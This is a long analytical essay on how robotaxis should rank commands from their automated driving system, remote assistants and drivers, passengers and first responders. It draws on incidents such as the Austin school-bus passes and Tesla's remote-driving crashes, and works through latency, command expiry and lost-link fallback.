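| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Whether the guidance conflicts with what the vehicle detects or creates a risk | The ADS |

Because approvals go out of date, it is better for the vehicle to check the road when it is about to act than only once, when the approval arrives. Motional's ADS checks the surroundings when it is about to carry out the manoeuvre, and May Mobility's can hold a suggestion back until the road allows it.

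Aurora's trucks don't accept remote steering, braking or acceleration, so even an intruder who broke into the company's network couldn't drive one. Merely forbidding staff to drive remotely doesn't provide this protection.

Waymo has an exception to its advice-only rule, which its letter says staff have used only in training. If a car has stopped partly in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. A car that had to move three metres sideways, at an average angle of 20 degrees to the lane, would travel about 9 metres, which takes 10 seconds at that speed. Traffic at 70 mph covers about 300 metres in that time, so the manoeuvre carries risk, but waiting in the lane for a tow truck would take far longer.

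Whether this prompt counts as advice is debatable. The agent doesn't steer the vehicle directly, but the prompt specifies the speed and steering angles, which leaves the ADS little to plan. For Shi and colleagues, the answer depends on whether the prompt goes to the planning software or straight to the controllers. Tesla's "nudge", a short move forwards or backwards at low speed, is hard to classify for the same reason.

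Tesla also allows the operator to drive the vehicle directly, after everything else has failed. The operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the vehicle then limits the speed to 10 mph. Elsewhere the letter gives a stricter condition, that direct input may begin only from a standstill. Tesla says this function lets it move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for an emergency crew or a field technician. The ADS has to grant access, so the vehicle can refuse to let remote driving start. For driving after access is granted, the letter describes limits on the operator but no right for the vehicle to refuse a particular steering command.

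### The case for advice only

Waymo argues in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its agents answer a specific request and then move on to another vehicle, rather than watching vehicles and waiting for trouble. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000, or roughly one for every 43 vehicles. This ratio works only if vehicles can operate safely on their own while they wait for an agent.

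Delay is also less dangerous when the remote operator advises the vehicle instead of driving it. A remote driver who sees a pedestrian late brakes late, but an ADS can brake for the pedestrian while it waits for advice. If no specialist answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's vehicles stop or move to a safe position if the connection fails during a request.

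Waymo offers a video as evidence that its cars can refuse a remote agent's advice. The agent suggests a route, but the car waits because it has detected a cyclist who will soon be in the way. When the road clears, the car backs up to make room, the agent proposes merging again, and the car merges. One chosen example can't show how reliably the cars do this, though Waymo says it validates the function with every software release.

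Waymo also had TÜV SÜD audit the programme in 2025. The auditors examined training and daily work, checked whether the agents' tasks met an industry definition of remote assistance, and concluded that the company followed that industry practice. This is good evidence that the agents don't drive, as defined there, but they can still give wrong answers while meeting the definition.

### The school bus in Austin

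On 12 January 2026, an agent gave one. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published the sequence of events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two swing-out stop signs were extended. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The street has no central divider, so Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop too, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to do so.

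Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

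The NTSB's account is preliminary. It doesn't explain why the agent answered "No", and the board has yet to determine the probable cause.

Waymo had already fixed a different fault with a similar result. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), traces that fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how the ADS predicted other road users' behaviour. While the vehicle waited for a school bus, the ADS sometimes classed it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way. The conflict was inside the ADS, which ranked not obstructing priority vehicles above remaining stationary. New software reversed that order, and Waymo finished installing it on 17 November, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

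Two days after the first incident, a Waymo vehicle passed a bus on a special-needs route. By the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, the Austin school district had documented 23 such passes, according to Education Week (2026). The district wanted Waymo to stop operating when pupils were travelling. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported a further pass on 25 March.

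NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the November fix was adequate, because most of the violations came after it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Waymo did not specify in that statement whether it had changed the vehicle's perception, the questions it sends or the training of its agents. The NTSB's account links only the 12 January pass to a remote answer, so the other cases may have had other causes.

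### Why the right to refuse gave no protection

A right to refuse an operator's answer protects people only if the vehicle has its own grounds for refusing. The car in Austin was free to reject the agent's "No", but it had sent the question because its own evidence was inconclusive, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer beyond that same uncertainty.

The cyclist in Waymo's video was a different matter. There the agent suggested a path, and the car could compare it with its own measurement of where the cyclist was heading. A vehicle that can't work out a route through roadworks can still detect a person standing on the route someone suggests. The protection depends on the kind of input:

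| Remote input | Grounds the vehicle has for refusing | Protection from the veto |
|---|---|---|
| A path around an obstacle | Its own detection of people and objects on the path | Good, for anything its sensors detect |
| An answer about a signal or object | The same evidence that left it unsure | Weak |
| An instruction to ignore a detected object | Whatever else it continues to detect there | Weak, or none if it ignores the whole area |

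Of the four forms of remote assistance in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), a remote operator's answer about a bus is closest to perception modification. The answer contains no path or pedal command, so it looks less like driving than a trajectory does, but the vehicle has less basis for refusing it.

The standard definition of remote assistance, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes from SAE J3016, covers situations that the ADS "cannot manage". Waymo says its cars also request help when they could confidently proceed alone, and that they resolve most requests themselves before an agent replies. In these easier cases the car has good grounds for rejecting a wrong answer, but its veto is a weaker safeguard when it does need help.

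This may get worse as the software improves. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. If the vehicles have learnt to handle obstacles, a larger share of the remaining interactions presumably involves interpreting a situation, such as what a flagger wants, where sensor data is less helpful.

Some of the remedy lies in how much weight the vehicle gives an answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car in Austin put the probability of active signals at 60%, and that agents get such questions wrong one time in fifty, whichever answer is correct. After a "No", the probability falls to:

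0.6 × 0.02 / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98) ≈ 0.03

A car that acts on the more likely answer would now drive on. But suppose passing a bus with active signals counts as 1,000 units of harm on average, and an unnecessary wait as 1. The car should then move only if the probability that the signals are active is below about 0.001, and 0.03 is thirty times that. A second "No" from someone who judged independently would reduce the probability to about 0.0006, which is low enough. In practice, two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake, so a second "No" would reduce the probability by less than this.

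Waiting at a school bus also usually causes little delay, because the bus will eventually fold in its stop arms and leave. A car could therefore accept "Yes, stay" from one agent at once but require further confirmation for "No, go", such as a second opinion or its own observation that the arms have folded. If a bus broke down with its arms out, the car would then wait longer than necessary, until someone with more authority had looked at the scene.

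The question was also ambiguous, because "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't make them out. Separate questions would let the car's software compare each answer with its own detections. If it detects a school bus with near certainty and the agent answers that there isn't one, that is a reason to distrust the agent's view of the whole scene. Agents also need a "can't tell" option. Waymo measures them on correctness and handling time, which is reasonable for a service with 400,000 rides a week but gives them a reason to answer quickly.

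A wrong answer about the bus didn't necessarily switch off collision avoidance. Waymo notes in its recall report on the earlier passes that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional, so the car would presumably have braked if a child had run into the road. But at the street's 35 mph limit, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 15 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, and the duty to wait exists because a child can appear closer than that.

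### Whether the remote assistant is driving

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, uses the Austin case to question the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Of its three questions about the case, by far the best is why the car followed the agent's answer. The other two are whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and neither points to a likely explanation. The Waymo agents who need only a foreign licence work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it left, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them too.

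The assurances vary in strength. Waymo wrote that its ADS *can* reject suggestions, which is still true after Austin. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. No manufacturer can promise this, because a vehicle that could always recognise such a conflict would have little need to ask for guidance. In its letter, Tesla promised limits and checks on remote commands, a narrower claim than the one the senator's report attributes to every company.

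Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, goes further than the senator. His *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* describes a case in San Francisco in which a remote assistant told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the junction, which led to a mishap with a crossing vehicle that had right of way, though nobody was seriously hurt. He argues that whoever decides to enter a junction against a red light is normally the driver, so an assistant whose input leads directly to a crash has done part of the driving, whatever the company calls the job.

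Waymo answers that the ADS is always in charge and that the assistant's information is only one more input. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, replies that an accelerator pedal is also one input among many in a modern car, and that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. He seems right on both points. An agent who tells the ADS the colour of a traffic light is doing part of what the driver of an ordinary car does.

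His suggestion that the car perhaps drops to SAE Level 2 while it waits for an answer is less convincing. At Level 2 a human supervises the driving throughout, whereas a Waymo agent answers a question and returns to the pool. Nobody in Michigan was responsible for watching the car pass the bus and stopping it, so the car had no such supervisor.

A priority rule should depend more on the effect of a remote operator's answer than on whether it is called advice or a command. When the vehicle can't check the answer, the person who gives it decides in practice, so the designer should treat it as a command and set stricter conditions on who may give it and on what evidence. This also affects who is blamed for a crash. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, objects to the companies' letters for implying that remote staff have no responsibility for safety because the computer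 is "responsible". But he doesn't want every crash blamed on a call-centre worker. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, proposes holding assistants and their employers accountable only as far as they could have avoided contributing to the harm, which in Austin would include whoever wrote the question.

### On-board functions that should outrank a remote driver

When a person drives remotely, the ADS no longer checks each manoeuvre. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes deployments in which the remote driver has a wheel, pedals, a 360-degree camera view and a headset for outside sounds. This equipment makes remote driving feasible, but the driver still reacts late to anything sudden. Koopman estimates that a person who joins a confusing scene from outside may need 45 seconds or even a minute to understand it, and that poor night video or missing directional sound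 makes this harder.

Emergency braking should therefore outrank the remote driver's accelerator, as in the BASt working group's use case for continuous remote driving, which requires the function. Even at Tesla's limit of 10 mph (4.5 m/s), a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² travels 6.6 metres before stopping if a remote driver takes 1.2 seconds to react, including the network delay, but only 1.7 metres if an on-board function reacts in 0.1 seconds. If a child stepped out four metres ahead, only the on-board function would stop the vehicle in time.

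The speed limit should also outrank the remote driver, because it applies whatever the sensors detect and so isn't affected by errors in detecting objects in the road. Anti-lock braking and stability control should outrank the remote driver too, since they respond to wheel slip that a remote driver can't feel. They rarely conflict with the remote driver's purpose because they don't determine where the vehicle goes.

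The planner's objections to a route are different. If the ADS stopped rather than cross a solid line, and the remote driver has taken over to steer around a fallen tree, letting the ADS block the same manoeuvre again would make the takeover pointless. Lane keeping has to yield for the same reason, though it might still warn the remote driver. Priority should stay with functions that react to an immediate danger using more recent information than the remote driver has, and whose intervention usually leaves the vehicle no worse off.

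Emergency braking usually meets both conditions. It stops meeting them when the object is not there and the vehicle can't stay where it is.

### When a false detection blocks a vehicle that must move

False detections are likely to be more common during event-triggered remote driving than in ordinary traffic, because the ADS has usually just stopped for something it can't resolve. Suppose that in 60 of 100 such stops the obstacle turns out to be steam, a shadow or a plastic bag. If the emergency brake uses the same sensors and similar software, it may well stop the vehicle for the same false obstacle as soon as the remote driver pulls away. Because the easy cases never reach a remote driver, a brake that is right nine times out of ten on the open road could be wrong most of the time during these events.

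If the remote operator cannot override the vehicle's braking, someone has to go to the vehicle. That is tolerable on a quiet side street but much less so in front of a fire station. *When Stopping Fails* reviews incidents in which stopped automated vehicles needed first responders, either to contact remote assistance or to disable the self-driving system by hand. Better remote control could spare first responders some of this work, but only if the operator can move the vehicle.

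Moving the vehicle can also be a mistake. Koopman recalls the Cruise robotaxi that hit a woman and then dragged her underneath it in a movement meant to make the scene safer. The car hadn't waited for remote help. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, California, its remote agent called the emergency number before directing the car to the kerb. After any collision, a vehicle should move only if its own sensors detect nobody close by and a person confirms that nobody is trapped. If the cameras can't show the space under the vehicle, that person must be at the scene.

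If there has been no collision, the remote operator should be able to override a false detection, but not by flooring the accelerator. The operator could mark only the detected object as harmless, then hold down a separate button while the vehicle creeps forward at 2 mph. At that speed, it covers 0.9 metres a second and can stop within a few centimetres, so a new detection would still stop it almost immediately. The vehicle would also stop if the operator released the button or the connection dropped. Even a slow vehicle can trap someone against a wall, so the override should not be available when the sensors classify the object as a person, unless a second operator or someone on the spot agrees.

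This doesn't help if the sensor is faulty. Mud on a camera can look like a new object in every frame, and the driver would have to keep marking objects that aren't there. A short-range sensor of another type could then take over detecting people nearby. Without one, the vehicle should wait for staff.

A level crossing is the exception to the walking-pace limit. To travel 15 metres and clear the tracks, a vehicle needs 17 seconds at 2 mph but a little over 3 seconds at 10 mph. Since the map shows where the crossings are, the vehicle can limit the higher speed to them. It can also let one remote operator override the brake there without waiting for a second operator, because the delay could leave the vehicle on the tracks when a train arrives.

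## Remote operator and people on board: whose command counts, and for how long

A person in a remotely driven vehicle sees the road directly, while the remote driver sees it on a screen and slightly late. But the person inside could be a trained employee, a drunk passenger or a child. The designer therefore has to decide which on-board controls work during remote driving, and how old a remote command can be before the vehicle rejects it.

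### Live or locked controls

Using the steering wheel or pedals takes control away from the remote driver unless they are locked, in which case they have no effect. German law allows either arrangement, depending on the operating company's plan, but leaves the engineering to the manufacturer. Baumann and colleagues list how to technically secure an override of remote driving among the questions that need an answer soon.

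Locking is easiest in a steer-by-wire vehicle, which has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so the software can ignore input from the steering wheel. In most cars a steel column connects the two, so the steering wheel turns whenever the remote driver steers, and a passenger can hold it still. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to enclose the wheel and pedals, which would also keep out a mechanic or firefighter who needs to steer the vehicle by hand.

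One reason to lock the onboard controls is that a passenger may grab the wheel in fright, as a joke or by accident, and the remote driver gets no warning. Another is responsibility. Maag, Gary and Neukum (2025), in *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation*, hold the remote driver responsible for driving safely, and it is hard to hold someone to that while a passenger can turn the wheel.

But locking takes control away from the only person who can see, hear and feel the situation at first hand. Fortune (2025) reported on a Tesla robotaxi that drove towards an oncoming train. Elias Martinez, who hosts a tracker of Tesla's driving software, took the near-accident as proof that the service still needed people on board. The software was at fault there, but a remote driver with a poor view could make the same mistake.

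The safety lost by locking the steering wheel depends on the vehicle's speed. At 10 mph, a vehicle braking at 8 m/s² stops in 1.3 metres, so a person who can only stop it can prevent nearly every collision that a person who can also steer could. At higher speeds, steering becomes more useful, but a passenger's mistaken pull on the wheel also becomes more dangerous. Passengers should probably never have a working steering wheel, but a trained monitor in the driving seat should.

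Germany's ordinance on remote driving requires a vehicle that locks the steering wheel to lock the pedals too. A passenger in the driving seat therefore can't be left with a working brake pedal and a locked wheel, which would be a sensible compromise because people already know what a brake pedal does.

### Passengers, safety monitors and first responders

Passengers press a stop button for very different reasons, such as seeing a cyclist whom the cameras missed or feeling sick. Sickness may be a fairly common reason during remote driving. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (Hans, Walter and Adamy, 2025) cites research that found remote driving often increases motion sickness among passengers.

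Two buttons would separate these cases. "Pull over" would be a request, and the remote operator could agree on a place with the passenger. "Stop now" would be a command that nobody could cancel until the vehicle had stopped, except on a level crossing, where the vehicle should clear the tracks first. The operator would have to speak to the passenger before restarting after an emergency stop. If the passenger pressed "Stop now" again, the vehicle would stay put until everyone had got out or staff had arrived. This would end the cycle of stopping and restarting that German law does not prevent, but it would let a prankster strand a vehicle.

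A safety monitor is trained and has a duty to watch the road, but may not be able to reach a steering wheel. Electrek described Tesla's monitors in Austin as having a finger on a kill switch, which may be the only control a monitor has in the passenger seat. A priority rule should therefore refer to the seat and its working controls instead of the job title.

First responders usually arrive after the vehicle has stopped. They need it to remain still while they work beside or under it, and they may be the only people who can see whether someone is trapped. A hold they set at the vehicle should therefore override commands from the ADS, the remote operator and anyone on board. The control centre should be able to release the hold only after the emergency service confirms that its people are clear.

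A first responder's request to move the vehicle needs more checking than a request to keep it stationary, because someone in a high-visibility jacket may not be a responder. The control centre could crush somebody by wrongly moving the vehicle, whereas wrongly keeping it stationary would block a street for a few minutes.

### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry that lets remote staff drive its vehicles outright, so of the seven, only Tesla's crash filings with the US regulator NHTSA can show crashes that happened under such driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, counted five by October 2026.

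| Date and place | What the vehicle hit | Speed | Reported harm | On board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph | Minor injuries to the monitor | Safety monitor, no passengers |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph | Scraped front-left wing and tyre | Safety monitor, no passengers |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | Property damage | No passengers |
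| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph | Property damage | No passengers |
| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph | Property damage | No passengers |

In both faster crashes, the monitor had asked for help. The July car had stopped at the side of the street and wouldn't move. The remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left across the street and hit the fence. According to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*, the injured monitor did not go to hospital. In January, the remote driver took over a stationary car and drove straight ahead into the barricade.

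It is unclear where the monitors were sitting. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, which relays a TechCrunch report, puts them behind the wheel in both cases. But a photograph in Common Dreams shows an Austin monitor in the front passenger seat on 27 June 2025, shortly before the first crash. Tesla's January filing, which the tracking site Platform Aeronaut reproduces in *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), records only that a monitor was present, not whether the wheel and pedals were live or whether the monitor tried to stop the car.

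A monitor with a working stop switch could probably have prevented the January crash. At 9 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² stops in one metre. With a second allowed for reaction, the monitor had to decide to stop about five metres before the barricade, in clear weather. But the monitor had just asked for an expert and had reason to trust the expert to know the way. In July, a left turn across the street could have looked like the start of a U-turn until the car reached the kerb.

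It might help if, before taking over, the remote driver told the monitor where the vehicle will go. The monitor could then press the switch as soon as the vehicle went anywhere else, without first working out what the remote driver intends.

The vehicle's own safety functions did not prevent contact with the fence or the barricade either, though both are large enough that a camera should detect them. Tesla's 10 mph limit on remote driving was more effective. All five crashes happened below that speed, which probably explains why the damage was so slight.

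Lambert observes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That is bound to be true, because a takeover without a collision produces no crash report. The newsletter Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, still put the number of these crashes at five in late November, but called them interventions. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many takeovers there were in total, so outsiders cannot calculate the crash rate. Five crashes in 500 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, and in 50,000 it would be 0.01%. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene.

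Even if remote drivers' crash rate were known, it would be hard to compare with the ADS's, because remote drivers take over vehicles that are already stuck. The ADS has trouble in tight spaces too. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) includes a January filing about a car that met a blocked alley, reversed by itself and hit an electricity pole at 1 mph. A fair comparison would look at how remote drivers and the ADS perform in the same tight spaces.

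### Why delay weakens a remote command

If the video and command delays total 300 milliseconds, the vehicle travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph, 2.5 metres at 30 km/h and 4.2 metres at 50 km/h before it can respond, in addition to the distance it covers while the remote operator reacts. A person on board also needs time to react but does not have the video and command delays.

The companies' answers to the senator give delays in one direction. Where a cell is blank, the senator's report quotes no figure.

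| Company | Average one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Waymo | 150 ms for US staff, 250 ms for staff overseas | |
| Zoox | | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | | |

The five companies with figures use remote staff mainly as advisers, so Tesla's missing figure matters most. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

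Delay nevertheless doesn't explain the worst Tesla crash well. At 8 mph, a car travels about a metre in 300 milliseconds, and a remote driver whose picture was that far behind should still have seen the fence coming. In Dallas, the car was wedged between a concrete mixer and an SUV. At 0.4 mph, it would have moved only five centimetres in 300 milliseconds, but the whole gap may have been no wider than that.

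Experience also matters. Hans and colleagues analysed trips by Vay's professional remote drivers on public roads in Las Vegas from August 2023 to October 2024. They counted harsh events, such as braking harder than 2.5 m/s², and measured how far each driver got per minute. Control of the vehicle improved with experience up to 600 km. Distance per minute rose mostly in the first 300 km and levelled off from 400 km, at 0.35 to 0.42 km (21 to 25 km/h). Detailed training for the area also helped. Two of the three authors work for Vay. The study didn't measure latency, so it can't show how much a slower link would have impaired these drivers' performance.

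The finding is awkward for a service that uses remote driving only when the ADS gets stuck. If an average rescue covers 100 metres, a remote driver would need 3,000 rescues to reach 300 km, so the company would have to provide most of the practice on ordinary trips or in training.

### Time stamps and expiry

To judge how stale a command is, the vehicle needs to know which picture the remote driver was looking at. It can stamp every camera picture with the time, and the control station can attach the stamp of the newest picture on the screen to every command it sends back. The vehicle then calculates:

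age = time the command arrives − time of the picture

Both times come from the vehicle's clock, so it doesn't have to agree with the remote operator's. A timestamp made when the operator presses the pedal would be less useful because it would leave out the video delay. With Motional's figures, the measured age would be 80 milliseconds when the information was actually 380 milliseconds old.

The designer can derive a limit from the distance the vehicle may travel on old information:

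maximum age = permitted distance ÷ speed

A vehicle travels two metres in 0.45 seconds at 10 mph, 0.24 seconds at 30 km/h and 0.14 seconds at 50 km/h. Even May Mobility's fastest average delay, 100 milliseconds each way, makes a round trip of 0.2 seconds, which is too long at 50 km/h. With that delay, a remote driver could go no faster than 36 km/h unless the designer accepted a distance longer than two metres.

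A steering or accelerator command should expire as soon as it exceeds the time limit. Permission to proceed can last longer, perhaps a few seconds, provided the vehicle checks the road again before it moves. A command to brake shouldn't expire in ordinary traffic.

Commands also need serial numbers because mobile networks can deliver messages in the wrong order. An older "accelerate" command that arrives after a newer "brake" command must not replace it.

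### After a lost connection

The vehicle can monitor the link by checking for a message at fixed intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds. If it treats the link as lost after three missing messages, many harmless interruptions will stop it. If it waits for twenty, it drives for a second without a driver, which is 14 metres at 50 km/h. It should therefore react in stages and stop accelerating well before it classes the link as lost.

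Each direction of the link needs its own check. If the picture freezes while commands still get through, the remote driver keeps seeing the same clear road. The vehicle can detect this from the time stamps, because the commands keep referring to the same old picture. The control station should also blank the screen or mark the picture as frozen, so that the driver doesn't act on it.

Once the link is lost, a reasonable order of fallback is:

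1. The vehicle drops all remote acceleration and keeps up any braking that the remote driver has begun.
2. It steers along a stopping path that it stored while the link still worked. Simply straightening the wheels would take it out of its lane in a bend.
3. If a monitor is in the driving seat, it sounds an alarm and gives the monitor control at the first touch of the wheel or pedals.
4. If nobody takes over and the ADS can drive on this stretch, the ADS looks for a better place to stop.
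5. Otherwise, the vehicle stops on the stored path, switches on its hazard lights and tries to reach the control centre over another network.

The second step matters more as speed rises. A vehicle braking gently at 3 m/s² needs 3.3 metres to stop from 10 mph (16 km/h) but 32 metres from 50 km/h, and no driver is watching while it stops.

According to the senator's report, a plan to pull over after a lost connection assumes the vehicle can do so without help. This objection is strongest when an event has triggered remote driving, because the ADS has just failed at that spot. The fourth step may then be unavailable, and the vehicle will stop wherever the stored path ends.

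When the connection returns, remote driving should not resume by itself. The remote driver needs a current picture and has to press the accelerator again, as after automatic braking.

### When stopping does harm

A vehicle that always stops when in doubt shifts part of the risk to other people. Baumann and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition can obstruct or even endanger traffic, depending on place and speed.

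A stopped vehicle can also be hit. In six of the 17 Tesla filings that Alvarez collected, another road user hit a stationary robotaxi. These were ordinary stops at junctions and red lights, where drivers expect vehicles to stop. A vehicle that stops without warning in a moving lane is presumably more likely to be hit. Moving to a safer position has its own risks, as in the Cruise dragging crash. In one of the other Tesla filings, a car with a punctured tyre hit the corner of a kerb at about 18 mph while pulling over.

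Lost connections can also affect a whole district at once. Fifty stopped vehicles can block an ambulance's route, and they all need help at the same time. If a network failure stopped 700 Waymo cars and each then needed one minute of help from one of the roughly 70 agents on duty, the last would wait about ten minutes after the network came back.

An ADS that is driving normally should therefore be allowed to finish its trip, or at least reach a parking space, when it loses a link that it isn't using. The German rule requires it to stop instead, in case it later needs help that nobody can give, but in a large network failure this would cause the blockage that emergency services fear. A remotely driven vehicle cannot continue without the link, because nobody would be driving it.

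### A priority table for all three parties

The following table applies to a remotely driven vehicle with a safety monitor in the driving seat, live on-board controls and passengers in the back. The link counts as good if the two delays total 0.2 seconds or less, the German threshold, and as late if they total more. It counts as lost after half a second without a valid command.

| Control | Good link | Late link | Lost link |
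|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | The hardest request from anyone | The hardest request from anyone | The hardest request from the monitor or the vehicle, plus remote braking already under way |
| Steering | Monitor, then remote driver | Monitor, then remote driver at reduced speed | Monitor, then the vehicle on its stored path |
| Accelerating | Monitor, then remote driver | Monitor; the remote driver may only hold or reduce speed | Monitor, then the ADS if it has taken over |
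| Moving off after a stop | Remote driver, if the monitor and the vehicle both agree | Monitor, by driving | Monitor, by driving |
| Passenger's "stop now" | Stops the vehicle | Stops the vehicle | Stops the vehicle |
| First responder's hold | Keeps the vehicle still | Keeps the vehicle still | Keeps the vehicle still |

The remote driver can accelerate through emergency braking only with the slow override for false detections. The monitor can cancel emergency braking as any driver can. When there is no monitor, the on-board wheel and pedals are locked and the monitor is removed from every cell of the table. Each control has a single ranking of the parties, so they can't outrank one another in a circle.

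An operator in Germany would have to change the first row, because remote braking ends there once the monitor uses the wheel. The vehicle could perhaps continue braking on its own, though the ordinance doesn't address this.

Suppose a remote operator is driving the shuttle past the parked van at 30 km/h, with a delay of 0.1 seconds in each direction. The employee is in the driving seat.

- **0 seconds:** A pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The remote driver's foot is on the accelerator.
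- **0.3 seconds:** The shuttle detects the pedestrian and brakes at 8 m/s². Remote accelerator commands are still arriving, but the hardest braking request wins.
- **0.9 seconds:** The employee pulls the wheel to the left and gets the steering. The braking continues, and the shuttle has already slowed to 13 km/h.
- **1.1 seconds:** The remote driver's brake command arrives and changes nothing.
- **1.3 seconds:** The shuttle stops about five metres short of the pedestrian, who steps back behind the van.
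- **2 seconds:** The connection fails. The last picture in the control centre shows an empty road.
- **2.3 seconds:** The remote driver presses the accelerator, and the command gets stuck in the network.
- **2.5 seconds:** The link counts as lost. The shuttle keeps its brakes on.
- **4 seconds:** The pedestrian sets off again.
- **5 seconds:** The connection returns and delivers the command. It refers to a picture three seconds old, so the shuttle discards it.

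The remote driver can now move off only if the picture is current, the employee has handed back the steering, and the sensors detect nobody close by.

The employee's pull on the wheel made no difference here because the brakes had already dealt with the danger. The employee's action could matter if the sensors missed the pedestrian. If both people need 0.9 seconds to react and brake at 8 m/s², the employee, using the brake pedal, stops the shuttle about 20 centimetres short of the pedestrian. If the remote driver brakes instead, the command takes effect 0.2 seconds later and the shuttle hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h.

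If the "stop now" button braked gently, a passenger who pressed it at the same moment as the employee acted would do no better than the remote driver. At 3 m/s², the shuttle would hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. The emergency button has to brake as hard as the pedal, which is another reason to give passengers who merely feel ill a separate button.

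## Does a fixed ranking beat case-by-case judgement?

The priority table for the remotely driven shuttle gives the employee's steering priority over the remote driver's, regardless of who is right. If the employee steers towards a cyclist whom only the remote driver has noticed, the shuttle follows the employee's steering. Software that compared the two commands might protect the cyclist, but it could also take half a second to compare them and then choose the wrong one.

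### The case for deciding in advance

A fixed ranking depends only on who is giving a command, so it takes effect almost at once. With three parties, each active or silent, there are eight combinations for each control, and a test team can try them all. When an arbiter weighs distances, speeds and probabilities, there are too many possible situations to test them all, so testers can only try a sample.

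People can also learn a ranking. A safety monitor who knows that pulling the wheel always works will pull it without hesitating, and a remote driver who knows the same rule can stop steering against the monitor. With a software arbiter, both would have to guess which command will take effect when they have the least time to think.

A fixed ranking also makes liability clearer, because the manufacturer decides before the trip whose command prevails, and a court can examine that decision in the design documents. If software arbitrates case by case, the court has to find out why it selected one command at a particular moment, and that may depend on a learned model that nobody can fully explain.

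### The case for judging each conflict

A fixed ranking is also a judgement, but one made years earlier by people who couldn't see the road. It gives priority to a role, which is a poor guide to who has the better view at a given moment. If the ranking is wrong for some kind of situation, it will be wrong every time that situation arises, in every vehicle that runs the software.

Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFe-Copilot*, built an arbiter that can take the situation into account. The arbiter uses a vision-language model, an AI model that accepts both images and text. The model receives three camera frames taken half a second apart, a short description of the driver's attention, steering and pedal use, and the automation's plan. It infers what the driver is trying to do, then chooses the driver's plan or the automation's, or combines the two.

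In one scenario, the driver brakes hard and glances left while a fire engine approaches in the opposite lane. The model infers that the driver probably wants to give way to it and that continuing at 20 mph is a bad idea. In another, sun glare has washed out the camera image, and the model defers to the driver. A driver-first ranking would have reached the same result in both cases, but it would also have put the driver first if the driver had been wrong.

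### When judging is worth its cost

A simple model shows how good an arbiter has to be. Assume that exactly one party is right in each conflict, and let H be the harm when the wrong one prevails. If the top-ranked party is wrong in a share p of conflicts, a fixed ranking loses on average:

p·H

An arbiter chooses wrongly in a share e of conflicts. Each conflict also costs d, for the delay while the software decides and the confusion of people who can't predict the result. The arbiter loses:

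e·H + d

Dividing both by H shows that the arbiter is better only if:

e + d/H < p

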